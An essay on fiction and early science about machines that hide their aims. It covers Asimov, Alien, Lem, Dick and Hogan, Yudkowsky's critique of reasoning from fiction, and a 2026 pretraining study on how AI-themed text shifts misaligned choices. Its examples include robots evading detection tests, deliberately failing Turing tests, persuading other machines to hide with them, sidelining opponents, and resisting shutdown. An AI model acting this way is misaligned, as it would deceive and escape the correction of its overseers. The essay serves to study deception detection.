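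In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997; republished by the MIT Press Reader in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether a computer like HAL could be guilty of murder. In English and American law, murder requires a guilty mind, which can consist of purposes and beliefs. Dennett thought that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, already had simple versions of both. He thought moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. HAL seems to have this, since it notices when a problem is new to it and complains that it can't put certain stories out of its mind.

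Dennett pointed out that this ability also lets a being deceive itself and others. A being that can sincerely promise to help can also do so insincerely. The study guide Shmoop treats HAL's plea to Bowman as a plain lie, but Dennett placed it somewhere between sincerity and a "cheap, desperate, canned ploy."

Dennett then considered the usual excuses for killing. The stress of the mission might have caused something like an emotional breakdown, which would reduce HAL's responsibility. HAL's training might have amounted to brainwashing if it left HAL unable to respond to reasons, but Dennett found little evidence of this beyond HAL's mistake. He thought the weakest point of the novel was its claim that HAL was practically incapable of error, because a heuristic program searches only the possibilities that look promising and must sometimes miss the right answer.

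Dennett gave most weight to duress. If he were defending HAL in court, he would argue that disconnecting it was assault rather than murder, because Bowman removed its memory without destroying it. If HAL didn't understand that it could wake up again, its trainers might deserve some of the blame for not telling it. Dennett gave no final verdict, and ended by asking what a person would do in HAL's place if they believed the mission mattered more than anything else.

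The argument that HAL acted under duress is stronger for its attacks on Poole and Bowman than for its killing of the three sleeping astronauts, who had not decided to disconnect it. Dennett also said little about the people who ordered HAL to keep the secret. On the novel's account, they are more to blame than the trainers, because they created the conflict, while the trainers at most failed to prepare HAL for one of its consequences.

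### A robot that spares people's feelings

In Asimov's "Liar!", published in Astounding in May 1941, the deception comes from a rule that everyone at U.S. Robots knows. A manufacturing accident has given a robot called Herbie the ability to read minds. While the staff try to work out what went wrong, Herbie talks to them individually. It falsely tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that a colleague she secretly loves also loves her. It also falsely tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will replace him.

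Asimov first set out the Three Laws in full in "Runaround" (1942), but "Liar!" already depends on the rule that a robot may not harm a human being. Herbie can feel people's disappointment, so it counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people what they want to hear. The lies come out when Bogert defies the director, who hasn't resigned, and when Calvin's colleague mentions that he is about to marry someone else. Calvin takes revenge by pointing out that the staff will suffer if Herbie tells them what went wrong in its construction, because a machine will have solved a problem they couldn't, and will also suffer if it doesn't tell them. Herbie can't find a way to avoid harming them, and its mind breaks down.

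Herbie's earlier lies come from following one rule too literally. It has no hidden principal and isn't trying to gain anything for itself. A conflict of rules later destroys it, but the earlier lies don't depend on that conflict. An inspector who read the rule would have found exactly what the designers intended. To see the problem, the inspector would also have needed to know that Herbie could read minds and counted disappointment as harm. The staff knew about the mind reading from the beginning, and Calvin understood robots better than anyone. She still believed Herbie, partly because she badly wanted its story to be true.

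### Machines that move their opponents aside

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950) applies the same rule to the government of the world. In 2052, four giant computers known as the Machines manage the economies of Earth's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries because they seem to be making small mistakes, such as producing too much steel and letting a canal in Mexico fall behind schedule. When he asks the Machines to explain, they reply only that the matter admits of no explanation. Members of the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines, hold important positions in industry, and Byerley suspects they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

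Calvin, now an old woman, tells him that the Machines can allow for disobedience in their calculations. The errors are deliberate and do slight economic damage to particular members of the Society, just enough to move them out of positions where they could threaten the Machines. She believes that the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. Because humanity now depends on them, they must first protect themselves. The Machines don't explain this because people would be unhappy to learn that they had lost control of their future.

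No one is secretly directing the Machines, and they don't need to break any rule. They are still closer to feigned friendliness than Herbie is, because they aim to stay in charge, which the Society openly opposes. They hide this aim because they can predict how people would react, and they look like loyal economic planners who occasionally get a figure wrong. Their motive seems kind, at least if Calvin is right, but that wouldn't make the arrangement more acceptable to someone who had lost a job because of it.

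Inspecting the Machines' instructions would have revealed very little. The First Law was publicly known, and the designers had used earlier machines to build them, over so many stages that no human could check the result in detail. Calvin relies instead on their behavior, particularly on who suffers from their errors. Random errors would hurt the Machines' supporters and opponents in rough proportion to their numbers, so a run of errors that keeps removing opponents is evidence of a purpose. Byerley had assumed that the Society caused the errors because its members were so often involved, but the same pattern would appear if the Machines were targeting them.

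### Ash and his employer

Ridley Scott's film *Alien* (1979) has the simplest explanation for a machine's deception. Ash is the science officer of the Nostromo, a commercial spaceship whose crew think he is human. When the ship receives a signal from an unexplored world, he reminds them that they will lose their pay if they don't investigate. Crewman Kane comes back with a creature attached to his face. Ripley, who is in command while the captain is outside, refuses to let Kane in because of quarantine rules. Ash opens the door anyway, apparently out of compassion.

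The crew have some reason to be suspicious of Ash, because the captain reveals that he replaced their usual science officer two days before the ship left its last port. Ripley searches the ship's computer and finds the real purpose of the detour. Their employer wants the alien brought back for study, and its order describes the crew as expendable. Ash then attacks her, and the others learn that he is a machine only when they fight him off. When they reconnect his severed head, he confirms the order.

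Ash deceives the crew on secret orders from the company. He understands those orders correctly, and they don't conflict with any other rules he follows. The TechnoCore also advises people whose lives it is willing to sacrifice, but it does so for its own purposes, while Ash mainly serves his employer's. This distinction matters little to the crew, who are in danger either way. It matters more for deciding who is responsible and how to prevent it from happening again, because destroying Ash leaves the company free to put another machine like him on its next ship.

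Reading the machine's instructions does expose the lie here, but Ripley finds the order too late because she has no reason to look earlier. The crew don't know that Ash is a machine, so they don't suspect that somebody programmed him, and the company that wrote the order doesn't want them to see it. The order doesn't explain everything he does. It makes the crew expendable but doesn't tell him to attack Ripley, and his severed head openly admires the alien as a "perfect organism" without conscience or remorse. Ash may have come to want the creature to survive for reasons that the company never gave him.

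## Stories about testing machines for hidden aims

The crew of the Nostromo discover what Ash is by accident, during a fight. In other stories, people already suspect that a machine is hiding something, and the plot follows their attempts to expose it. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) collects two such stories, "Little Lost Robot" and "Evidence", which had appeared in *Astounding* a few years earlier. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist from "Liar!", investigates in both.

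### One robot in sixty-three

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) takes place at Hyper Base, an asteroid station where scientists are developing an interstellar drive. Their work sometimes exposes them to gamma rays, at doses that people can safely withstand for a short time but that can destroy a robot's brain. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to drag the scientists out, even when ordered to stay away, because the First Law takes priority over obeying orders. U.S. Robots therefore secretly built a few robots with a weakened First Law, which forbids them to harm people but doesn't require them to prevent harm.

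Calvin learns about these robots only when one goes missing, and she thinks the change is dangerous. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Letting go wouldn't break the weakened law, because the robot could still prevent the injury at that moment. Standing by while the weight fell wouldn't break it either.

The missing robot, Nestor 10, had annoyed the physicist Gerald Black, who swore at it and told it to go lose itself. It did so by joining 62 ordinary robots of the same model on a visiting cargo ship. The company puts no serial numbers on this model, to keep the modification secret, so the ship now holds 63 identical robots, all of which deny having worked at the base. The mathematician Peter Bogert thinks Nestor 10 is just cleverly following an urgent order. Calvin fears that it also has a growing need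 to outwit people, whom it considers inferior. In either case, it has an aim its owners oppose, and it hides by acting like a robot they would trust.

Calvin first suggests destroying all 63 robots, which would require no test. Each one costs $30,000, so Bogert insists on trying to find the right one. Calvin spends five hours asking every robot the same questions while a hidden machine records the answers. Bogert compares the wording of the answers and the delay before each one, but finds nothing unusual. He also talks to the other modified robots and reports that they are "above normal in friendliness if anything." This doesn't reassure Calvin, because one of the robots she interviewed has just lied to her despite the strictest order to tell the truth. She wants a difference large enough to see with the naked eye, because a small irregularity in a graph might lead them to the wrong robot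 and let Nestor 10 leave.

In the first experiment, the robots watch from stalls around a seated man as a weight falls toward him and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The First Law compels the ordinary robots to rush forward, even after they have seen several times that the man is safe. Nestor 10 is free to stay where it is, but it rushes forward with the rest all ten times. Bogert had hoped surprise would slow it down on the first drop. But in Asimov's robots a voluntary movement is about as fast as a forced one, so the timings don't distinguish Nestor 10 from the others. The experiment fails because Nestor 10 can copy an ordinary robot's behavior with no disadvantage to itself.

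In the second experiment, Calvin puts high-voltage cables between the robots and the man and tells the robots that touching the cables means death, although a hidden switch would cut the current. Ordinary robots should still rush forward, because protecting a human outranks protecting themselves. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone, so self-preservation should keep it in its seat. When the weight falls, none of the 63 robots moves.

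Calvin questions the robots one at a time, and each explains that it would have died before reaching the man, so it would have saved nobody and been unable to help anyone in the future. One of them had suggested this argument when they talked the night before, but they can't say which one. Nestor 10 had persuaded the others to stay where they were because it expected to die if it joined them in trying to save the man.

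Calvin's mistake was to announce the experiment and then leave the robots together. She may also have been wrong to assume that Nestor 10 had no orders that applied to the situation, because Black had told it to lose itself, and obedience outranks self-preservation. If the other robots had rushed at the cables, Nestor 10 might have had to join them to stay lost.

The third experiment relies on a difference in knowledge unrelated to the First Law. The modified robots learn physics at Hyper Base, whereas the ordinary ones can detect radiation but can't tell one kind from another. Bogert tells each robot separately that gamma rays, which would kill it instantly, will lie between it and a person in danger. The robots then go directly to their stalls, with no chance to talk. Bogert suggests also asking them about the wavelengths of gamma rays, but Calvin refuses because Nestor 10 could pretend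 not to know, and the question would warn it about the experiment.

This time Calvin sits in the chair herself. As the weight falls, a single robot stands up, takes two steps and stops. The rays are actually infrared, which is ordinary heat, and only Nestor 10 can tell that they are harmless. It expected the others to rush forward, so it started to do the same. It remembered a fraction of a second too late that the others couldn't identify the rays. Nestor 10 then comes at Calvin, saying that no one must find it, and Black stops it with a burst of real gamma rays.

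Nestor 10 could have beaten this test by staying in its seat. To pass as an ordinary robot, it had to predict what ordinary robots would do, and Calvin found a case where its extra knowledge was likely to make it predict wrongly. This kind of test needs a group of honest machines for comparison and testers who know exactly what those machines know. Calvin was also lucky, because Nestor 10 almost noticed its mistake in time. She then had the other modified robots destroyed instead of relying on the method again.

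### A robot or a very good man

In "Evidence" (1946), Stephen Byerley, later the World Co-ordinator in "The Evitable Conflict", is a district attorney running for mayor. Francis Quinn, a behind-the-scenes politician, claims that Byerley is a robot. Quinn's investigators have never seen him eat, drink or sleep. According to Quinn, a car accident crippled the real Byerley, who built a robot to take his place and now lives with it, posing as its old teacher, John.

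Calvin and Alfred Lanning, the company's elderly former research director, visit Byerley, and Calvin hands him an apple. Byerley eats it, to Lanning's relief, but Calvin says this proves nothing, because anyone able to make such convincing skin and eyes would also have given the robot a way to eat in an emergency.

Susan Calvin tells Quinn that he could prove Byerley is a robot by dissecting him or taking an X-ray, or try to prove it by studying his behavior. No robot can break the Three Laws, so if Byerley broke one, he would have to be human. But if he kept them all, he could be a robot, or he "may simply be a very good man," because the laws are also the basis of many human ethical systems. A decent person protects others, generally respects authority, and looks after himself when this doesn't conflict with his other duties.

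Studying Byerley's behavior can't help Quinn, because it can only prove that Byerley is human. Calvin looks into his career and finds that he has never asked a jury for a death sentence, opposes capital punishment, and gives money to research on the brains of criminals. Lanning objects that a robot couldn't be a prosecutor, because prosecution harms the people it convicts. Calvin replies that Byerley only establishes the facts and so protects society, while others pass sentence and carry it out. More good deeds of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, because each would be about as likely from a robot as from a good man.

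Quinn also tries to get physical evidence. He sends a man with a search warrant and a hidden X-ray camera, but Byerley points out that the warrant covers his house and not his body. The warrant also calls the house his, which implies that he is human, because robots can't own property. The secret photograph is useless because Byerley is wearing an X-ray shield. Quinn expects the public to take this as a confession, while Byerley says he is defending his right to privacy. A robot would have more reason than most humans to wear a shield, so the shield is some evidence for Quinn's claim, but much weaker than a clear X-ray would be.

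During a speech to a hostile crowd, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley knocks him down, Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and Byerley wins the election. Shortly before he takes office, she tells him that a robot could have thrown that punch only if the heckler was a robot too. John had been away in the country for three months before the election, and Lanning had estimated that someone with the right equipment could build a humanoid robot in two months.

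Byerley never admits to this, but he does admit that his side spread the rumor that he couldn't hit a man. The rumor made the public see a punch as the decisive test, and he then arranged the speech so that somebody would probably challenge him. The test was sound only if the man he hit was human, which nobody thought to check. Calvin later says she thinks Byerley was a robot, but he had his body atomized when he died, so no one can prove it.

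If Byerley is a robot, he hides what he is, but his aims are probably as good as they look. Calvin even thinks a robot would make the best possible mayor. It is harder to tell whether a machine is really friendly or behaves well only because it expects people to punish anything else. Good conduct fits both explanations here too, but one clear betrayal could settle the question. Byerley wants to commit the violation that will clear him, whereas a machine that feigns friendliness wants to avoid the one that would expose it. Its observers could therefore wait a long time for proof, and might get it only when the machine no longer cares what they think.

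### Machines that pass as people

In "The Inquest" (1968), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a spaceship commander faces a similar problem without an expert like Susan Calvin to help him. Pirx, the hero of a series of Lem's stories, takes a ship to Saturn with a crew of humans and androids that look exactly like them. The voyage is a trial for manufacturers who hope to sell androids as crew members, and Pirx has to judge how well each crew member performs without knowing who is human. Some of them tell him privately what they are, but he can't check what they say.

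One android plans to use the voyage to show that its kind is superior. Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, an overview of the series and its film adaptation, describes the android as a "mechanical usurper" that makes no secret of its wish to rule the world. It does hide which crew member it is, so Pirx knows its aim but has to identify the android before it can act.

Near Saturn's rings, the android causes an emergency and waits for Pirx to react. It expects him to give an order that will let it accelerate hard enough to kill the humans but not damage its own stronger body, so that he will be blamed for the deaths. Pirx can't decide what to do and says nothing. The android then has to act without the order, and it destroys itself in the attempt. The humans return safely, and a tribunal later examines why Pirx failed to give an order.

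Kirkus Reviews called the story a "choppy and overinvolved Turing test." The test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, has a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Pirx has much more evidence than Turing's judge, since he lives and works with the crew, but his observations aren't enough to identify the android. The android reveals itself because its plan depends on Pirx, and it wrongly predicts what he will do.

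Nestor 10 also fails because of a bad prediction, but Calvin causes it deliberately, whereas Pirx succeeds by accident. His method assumes that machines understand people less well when people hesitate or act against their own interests. A machine that had spent more time with indecisive people might have allowed for such behavior. The method is also very dangerous, because the android reveals itself only by trying to kill the crew.

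In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), machines pass as people during a long war between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. The UN side built self-replicating robots called claws, which began designing new models in their underground factories. Some of the new models look human, including a wounded soldier who begs for help and a small boy, David, who carries a teddy bear. Soldiers take pity on them and let them into their bunkers, where the robots kill everyone.

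An American officer, Major Hendricks, goes to meet the Soviets and finds only three survivors, two soldiers named Klaus and Rudi and a woman named Tasso. They explain that the machines carry numbers. The wounded soldier is Variety One and David is Variety Three, so there must be a second variety that nobody has recognized. People can now spot a David easily because they have seen so many identical ones, but they can't tell whether a stranger is human or a type of machine they haven't met before.

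The survivors also fear the unknown model. Klaus shoots Rudi and claims he was the second variety, but Rudi's body turns out to be human. Cutting someone open is a reliable test in this story, but it kills every human the testers wrongly suspect. Tasso later destroys Klaus, who is a robot, which convinces Hendricks the danger is over. He lets her take the only available rocket to the UN's base on the Moon. Then he finds a plate on Klaus's remains that marks him as Variety Four, and sees a group of machines approaching, several of which look exactly like Tasso.

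Hendricks trusted Tasso partly because she had exposed a machine, but this was good evidence only if machines never attacked each other. Dick ends the story with Hendricks realizing that one of Tasso's weapons was made to destroy other robots. An investigator who relies on one suspect machine to inform on another has to consider whether the informer has its own reasons to get rid of the other.

### Provoking a machine on purpose

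In James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), researchers try to provoke the behavior they fear. A computer network runs much of the novel's twenty-first-century world. When people on the Moon ask it to clear a ridge quickly, it bombards the ridge with material from a launcher meant for sending cargo into space, and nearly kills a survey team. The network isn't hiding anything, so this is a failure by context change. A more intelligent system might understand what people meant, but it might also resist being switched off.

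Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, proposes an experiment in which his team installs an advanced AI, Spartacus, on an isolated space station with robots it can use for repairs. They interfere with its power supply to see whether it will defend itself and whether they can still shut it down. Spartacus first repairs the damage and finds ways around it. As the attacks continue, it learns to prevent them, and the experiment turns into a war with the soldiers on board. The fighting ends when Spartacus works out that the humans are thinking beings who want to survive as much as it does.

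Provoking a machine has a clear advantage over watching it do its normal work. A machine that resists only when someone tries to switch it off may never show this in years of ordinary service, so Dyer's team creates that situation on a station where a bad result should do limited harm. But they assume that Spartacus can't reach anything outside the station, and that its behavior there is a good guide to how a similar system would behave on Earth. The second assumption is doubtful because their attacks teach Spartacus to defend itself, and a system that nobody had attacked might never have become so hostile.

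The experiment also depends on Spartacus reacting openly. It begins with no idea that people are testing it, or even that they have minds, so it has no reason to pretend. If it had understood the experiment's purpose, it could have let the team switch it off a few times and waited for them to connect it to the network on Earth. Hogan's test would therefore be much more useful for finding out whether a naive machine could become dangerous than for exposing one that was already hiding its aims.

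A remark in Ian McDonald's *River of Gods* (2004) raises a similar problem, that an AI clever enough to pass a Turing test would also be clever enough to know to fail it. The novel is set in India in 2047, when laws ban the most advanced AIs and special police hunt them down, so an AI has good reason to look less capable than it is. Passing the test would show that it can converse like a human, but failing could mean either that it can't or that it is hiding the ability. Since then, even digital organisms far too simple to understand a test have come to behave differently during one.

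Turing's test assumes that the machine is trying to pass. That is reasonable if passing brings a reward, but in McDonald's fictional India, passing could lead to the machine's destruction. The police would learn more from tasks in which the AI has to use its full ability to get something it wants. Calvin tried something similar when she used electric cables to make it dangerous for Nestor 10 to copy the other robots, but Nestor 10 found a way around that test. An AI might likewise give up the prize to protect its secret, so the police would also need to know how much it wanted the prize.

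## What stories can and cannot show about real machines

Calvin's last experiment catches Nestor 10 because Asimov chose that ending. He could have let the robot stay in its seat, and neither ending would change how real robots behave. Stories like this may still teach us something, but a reader has to allow for the author's control over the outcome.

Yudkowsky thought that most people who discussed AI failed to do this. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the wiki entry *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. He set out the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

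### Why a story is not an observation

Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first brought up the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them thought the films were true, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, when the war in *The Terminator* was supposed to start. But they responded to the idea of a very smart AI by asking whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on another planet.

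Yudkowsky had caught himself doing the same thing. Someone argued that Vernor Vinge must not expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveler in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. He could properly say only that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen.

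A story about a treacherous machine can be weak evidence about real machines if its author knows the subject and is trying to forecast. Usually, though, it is little evidence either way, because betrayal makes a good plot and writers would be about as likely to produce such stories whether or not real machines were likely to be treacherous. Ten of these stories are hardly better evidence than one, particularly when the writers have read each other's work.

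The needs of a plot also distort what happens in stories. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but not much fun to watch. Stories about machines with hidden aims have a similar bias. A machine that stays friendly gives a writer little conflict to write about, and if a machine fools everyone forever, there is no scene in which the characters find out. Fictional machines therefore get caught or reveal themselves more often than real ones might.

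Yudkowsky thought that correcting for such biases would not be enough, because an author has to settle every detail and can't write "I don't know." He illustrated this with a parody in which a hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an ordinary crowbar with 20 percent probability. Details make a story more vivid but less likely to come true. A plot that depends on five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, has about a 3 percent chance of coming true.

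He also objected to starting a discussion with a scenario from a film. He called the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition." One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so a 100-bit proposition starts with odds of about one to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are still only one to four, but another seven bits raise them to 32 to one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find a scenario that deserves attention, and people skip that step when they start with a film.

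A film can also anchor discussion of AI. *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, so they ask who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the future depends on how people build the first AIs. Yudkowsky thought the worst harm was that other people's imaginations keep readers from using their own. He cited psychological research in which glimpsing a single word influenced people's probability estimates, but he had no measurement of a film's effect, which could be smaller than he feared.

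### Robots that rebel like humans

Yudkowsky had criticized the content of these stories six years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. Its preface describes how writers cast AIs as enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray people, or comrades whose affection might not last. He traced these plots to human social instincts and the evolution that produced them. On this view, the stories are better evidence about their writers than about AI.

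Yudkowsky's treatise has a section titled "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity," followed by an interlude on movie clichés about AIs. An earlier section treats selfishness as an evolved trait. Humans resent their masters because they descend from social animals that competed with one another, and an AI would not share that history. Čapek's Radius is an early example of the kind of robot Yudkowsky found absurd.

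This criticism removes one reason to expect a machine to turn on people, but it leaves others. The AI in the car factory, for example, resists its owners without resenting them. Someone who learned about AI from films might look for anger or wounded pride in such a machine and find neither. The criticism is also weaker for a machine that learns by imitating human writing, which is full of resentment and rebellion.

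### Stories as thought experiments

*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, quotes a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who complained that some "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The post names Yudkowsky as one of the futurists Fehlinger meant. But Yudkowsky's essay allows that an author's forecast may count as some evidence, and the appendix to *Creating Friendly AI* lists fiction with relevant plot elements.

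Stories are easier to defend as thought experiments. Philosophers also use invented cases to test whether a general claim has exceptions, and the events don't need to have happened for this to work. If someone claims that a test will always expose a deceptive machine, one coherent story in which the test fails refutes the claim, even if the story is unlikely.

Dick's "Second Variety" is useful because Tasso is a counterexample to Hendricks's assumption that machines never attack each other. A reader can accept that point without believing that killer robots will ever pass as human.

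Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" can't show how often a machine that exposes another would be treacherous. Tasso betrays Hendricks because Dick wanted that ending. To decide how far to trust one AI's report on another, an investigator would need to know how often honest and dishonest AIs make such reports, and Dick had no way of knowing that.

A story is also a poor guide to whether a scenario is coherent if its author skips the difficult steps. In his novel, Ryan makes a fairly good case that a program could hide in a network, but a much weaker one that it could learn to understand the people hunting it, because he doesn't explain how it would learn this. Readers may not notice the gap, since both parts work equally well as plot.

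### Stories as training data

In his essay, Yudkowsky worried about what stories do to people. Large language models have since raised the possibility that stories affect machines directly. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, including science fiction and essays about dangerous AI. Their developers then instruct them to act as AI assistants, and in that role a model might draw partly on what it has learned about how AIs behave.

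A language model might learn to misbehave from stories about AI that misbehaves. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote about this possibility in March 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment." A misaligned AI is one whose aims or behavior conflict with what its developers intended. If a language model lies to avoid being switched off, its resemblance to Arthur C. Clarke's HAL doesn't show that Clarke predicted it, because the model may have learned the behavior from stories like his. Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

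Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early experiment on this in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, the researchers trained Claude on invented articles and blog posts. One set described Claude as often engaging in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly, and the other described it as never doing so. When given a difficult task that tempted it to cheat, the version trained on the reports of cheating cheated more often. Further training aimed at its behavior removed most of the effect.

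In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues went further by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including negative mentions of characters such as HAL 9000. They trained two others on unfiltered text with about 1 percent of extra documents, which showed AIs making bad choices in high-stakes situations for one model and good choices for the other. Other language models wrote these documents, which ranged from research papers to science fiction passages and film summaries.

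The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered situations similar to those in the 2,671 scenarios from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

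| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by six percentage points on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook questions. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Filtering also helped, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the result doesn't show that fiction was to blame.

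The researchers then trained all four models in the same way to be assistants. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained only on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one also trained on documents about aligned AIs. Surprisingly, the model given extra documents about misaligned AIs now did better than the one given only ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to target in later training. However, they found lasting harm in some versions that received the bad examples only near the end of initial training.

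Tice and colleagues also tested stories about good machines on their own. One collection contained 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by an invented symbol. Both worked far less well than the documents about specific high-stakes choices, which resembled the test questions more closely and contained less plot and scenery. The researchers did not run a matching test with stories about evil machines, so the experiment does not show whether novels like Ryan's do any harm.

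The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Choosing a deceptive action from two written options is much easier than deceiving someone, and models this small can't carry out a complicated plan. Training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so the six-point increase could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The drop from 45 to 9 percent is much harder to explain that way.

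The AI Futures Project doubts that stories matter much to the AIs people actually use. It argues that a model's behavior depends far more on the training developers do after the initial training on text. Claude 4's initial training text included plenty of science fiction, but the model mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be. The group expects power-seeking to come mainly from training that rewards a model for succeeding at hard problems, regardless of what text it was trained on. It also says that any single new story would have very little effect, and that if the effect of stories proves serious, developers should clean up their training data instead of asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI.

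The 2026 results support part of this argument, since ordinary assistant training more than undid the effect of bad examples spread throughout the initial training text. But the benefit of good examples survived the same training, so early training text can have a lasting influence. The experiment didn't test whether training that rewards models for solving hard problems would overwhelm that influence.

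## Warnings from scientists before 2000

Most scientists who warned about intelligent machines before 2000 worried about losing control of them. That can happen without any deception, if a machine is too fast to stop or people gave it the wrong goal. The worry that a machine might feign friendliness is narrower, and several writers often cited as forerunners of it never raised it. I. J. Good in 1970 and Vernor Vinge in 1993 came closest, since both imagined a machine giving useful advice to escape its owners' control.

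### Turing's deliberate mistakes

Alan Turing described a deceptive machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed his test. Critics might say that an interrogator could expose a computer by giving it sums, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the test would get some sums wrong on purpose, choosing its errors so as to mislead the interrogator. If the machine had a mechanical fault, it would probably give itself away by choosing the wrong kind of error.

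Earlier in the paper, Turing gives a sample exchange in which the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the respondent answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error or say whether the respondent is a person or a machine. The error may be his own mistake, but the machine he imagines would behave in just this way.

Turing's machine needs some model of what the interrogator will believe, and it hides both its identity and its skill at arithmetic. But it isn't feigning friendliness, because it has no aim that the interrogator would oppose if he knew about it. Its programmers built it to play a game, and the interrogator knows that one of the players may be trying to fool him. McDonald's fictional AI would fail the test on purpose to stay alive, whereas Turing's machine makes arithmetic mistakes to pass. Passing has no further consequences.

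The last section of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is less famous for deception, but it comes closer to the later worry about AI feigning friendliness. Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside," though still able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. He also described learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher, and thought a great many behaviors would probably do so.

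Turing concluded from this only that the machine should search partly at random. He did not discuss which solution the teacher would get, or how the teacher could tell. A machine that shares its teacher's goals would satisfy the teacher, but so would one that behaves well only until the lessons stop, and a teacher who can't see inside the machine would have trouble telling them apart.

Alan Turing gave an example of how little a machine's past answers can reveal. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried. He used the example to argue that if observers can't find the rules behind such a simple program, their failure to find laws of human behavior doesn't show that there are none.

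Turing's 1951 warnings were about control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him asking where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. He supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments," but thought we should feel greatly humbled even so. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes another text from that year, in which he expected machines to take control at some stage. He didn't suggest in either passage that they would hide this intention beforehand.

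### Wiener's fast machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine sooner or later, but argued that a machine works so quickly that they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished.

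Wiener's best evidence was a checkers program that learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. He thought that similar machines might one day decide when to start a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win according to those rules while destroying the country. His milder example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

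In these cases the machine does exactly what its instructions reward and doesn't try to hide it. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." This is good advice about failure by context change, but it wouldn't help an owner find out whether a machine that seems to share his purpose really does.

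Some of Wiener's phrases can be mistaken for descriptions of a scheming machine. He wrote that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of a machine's "real tactical intentions." In context, they lose track because the machine goes through too many steps too quickly, not because it misleads them.

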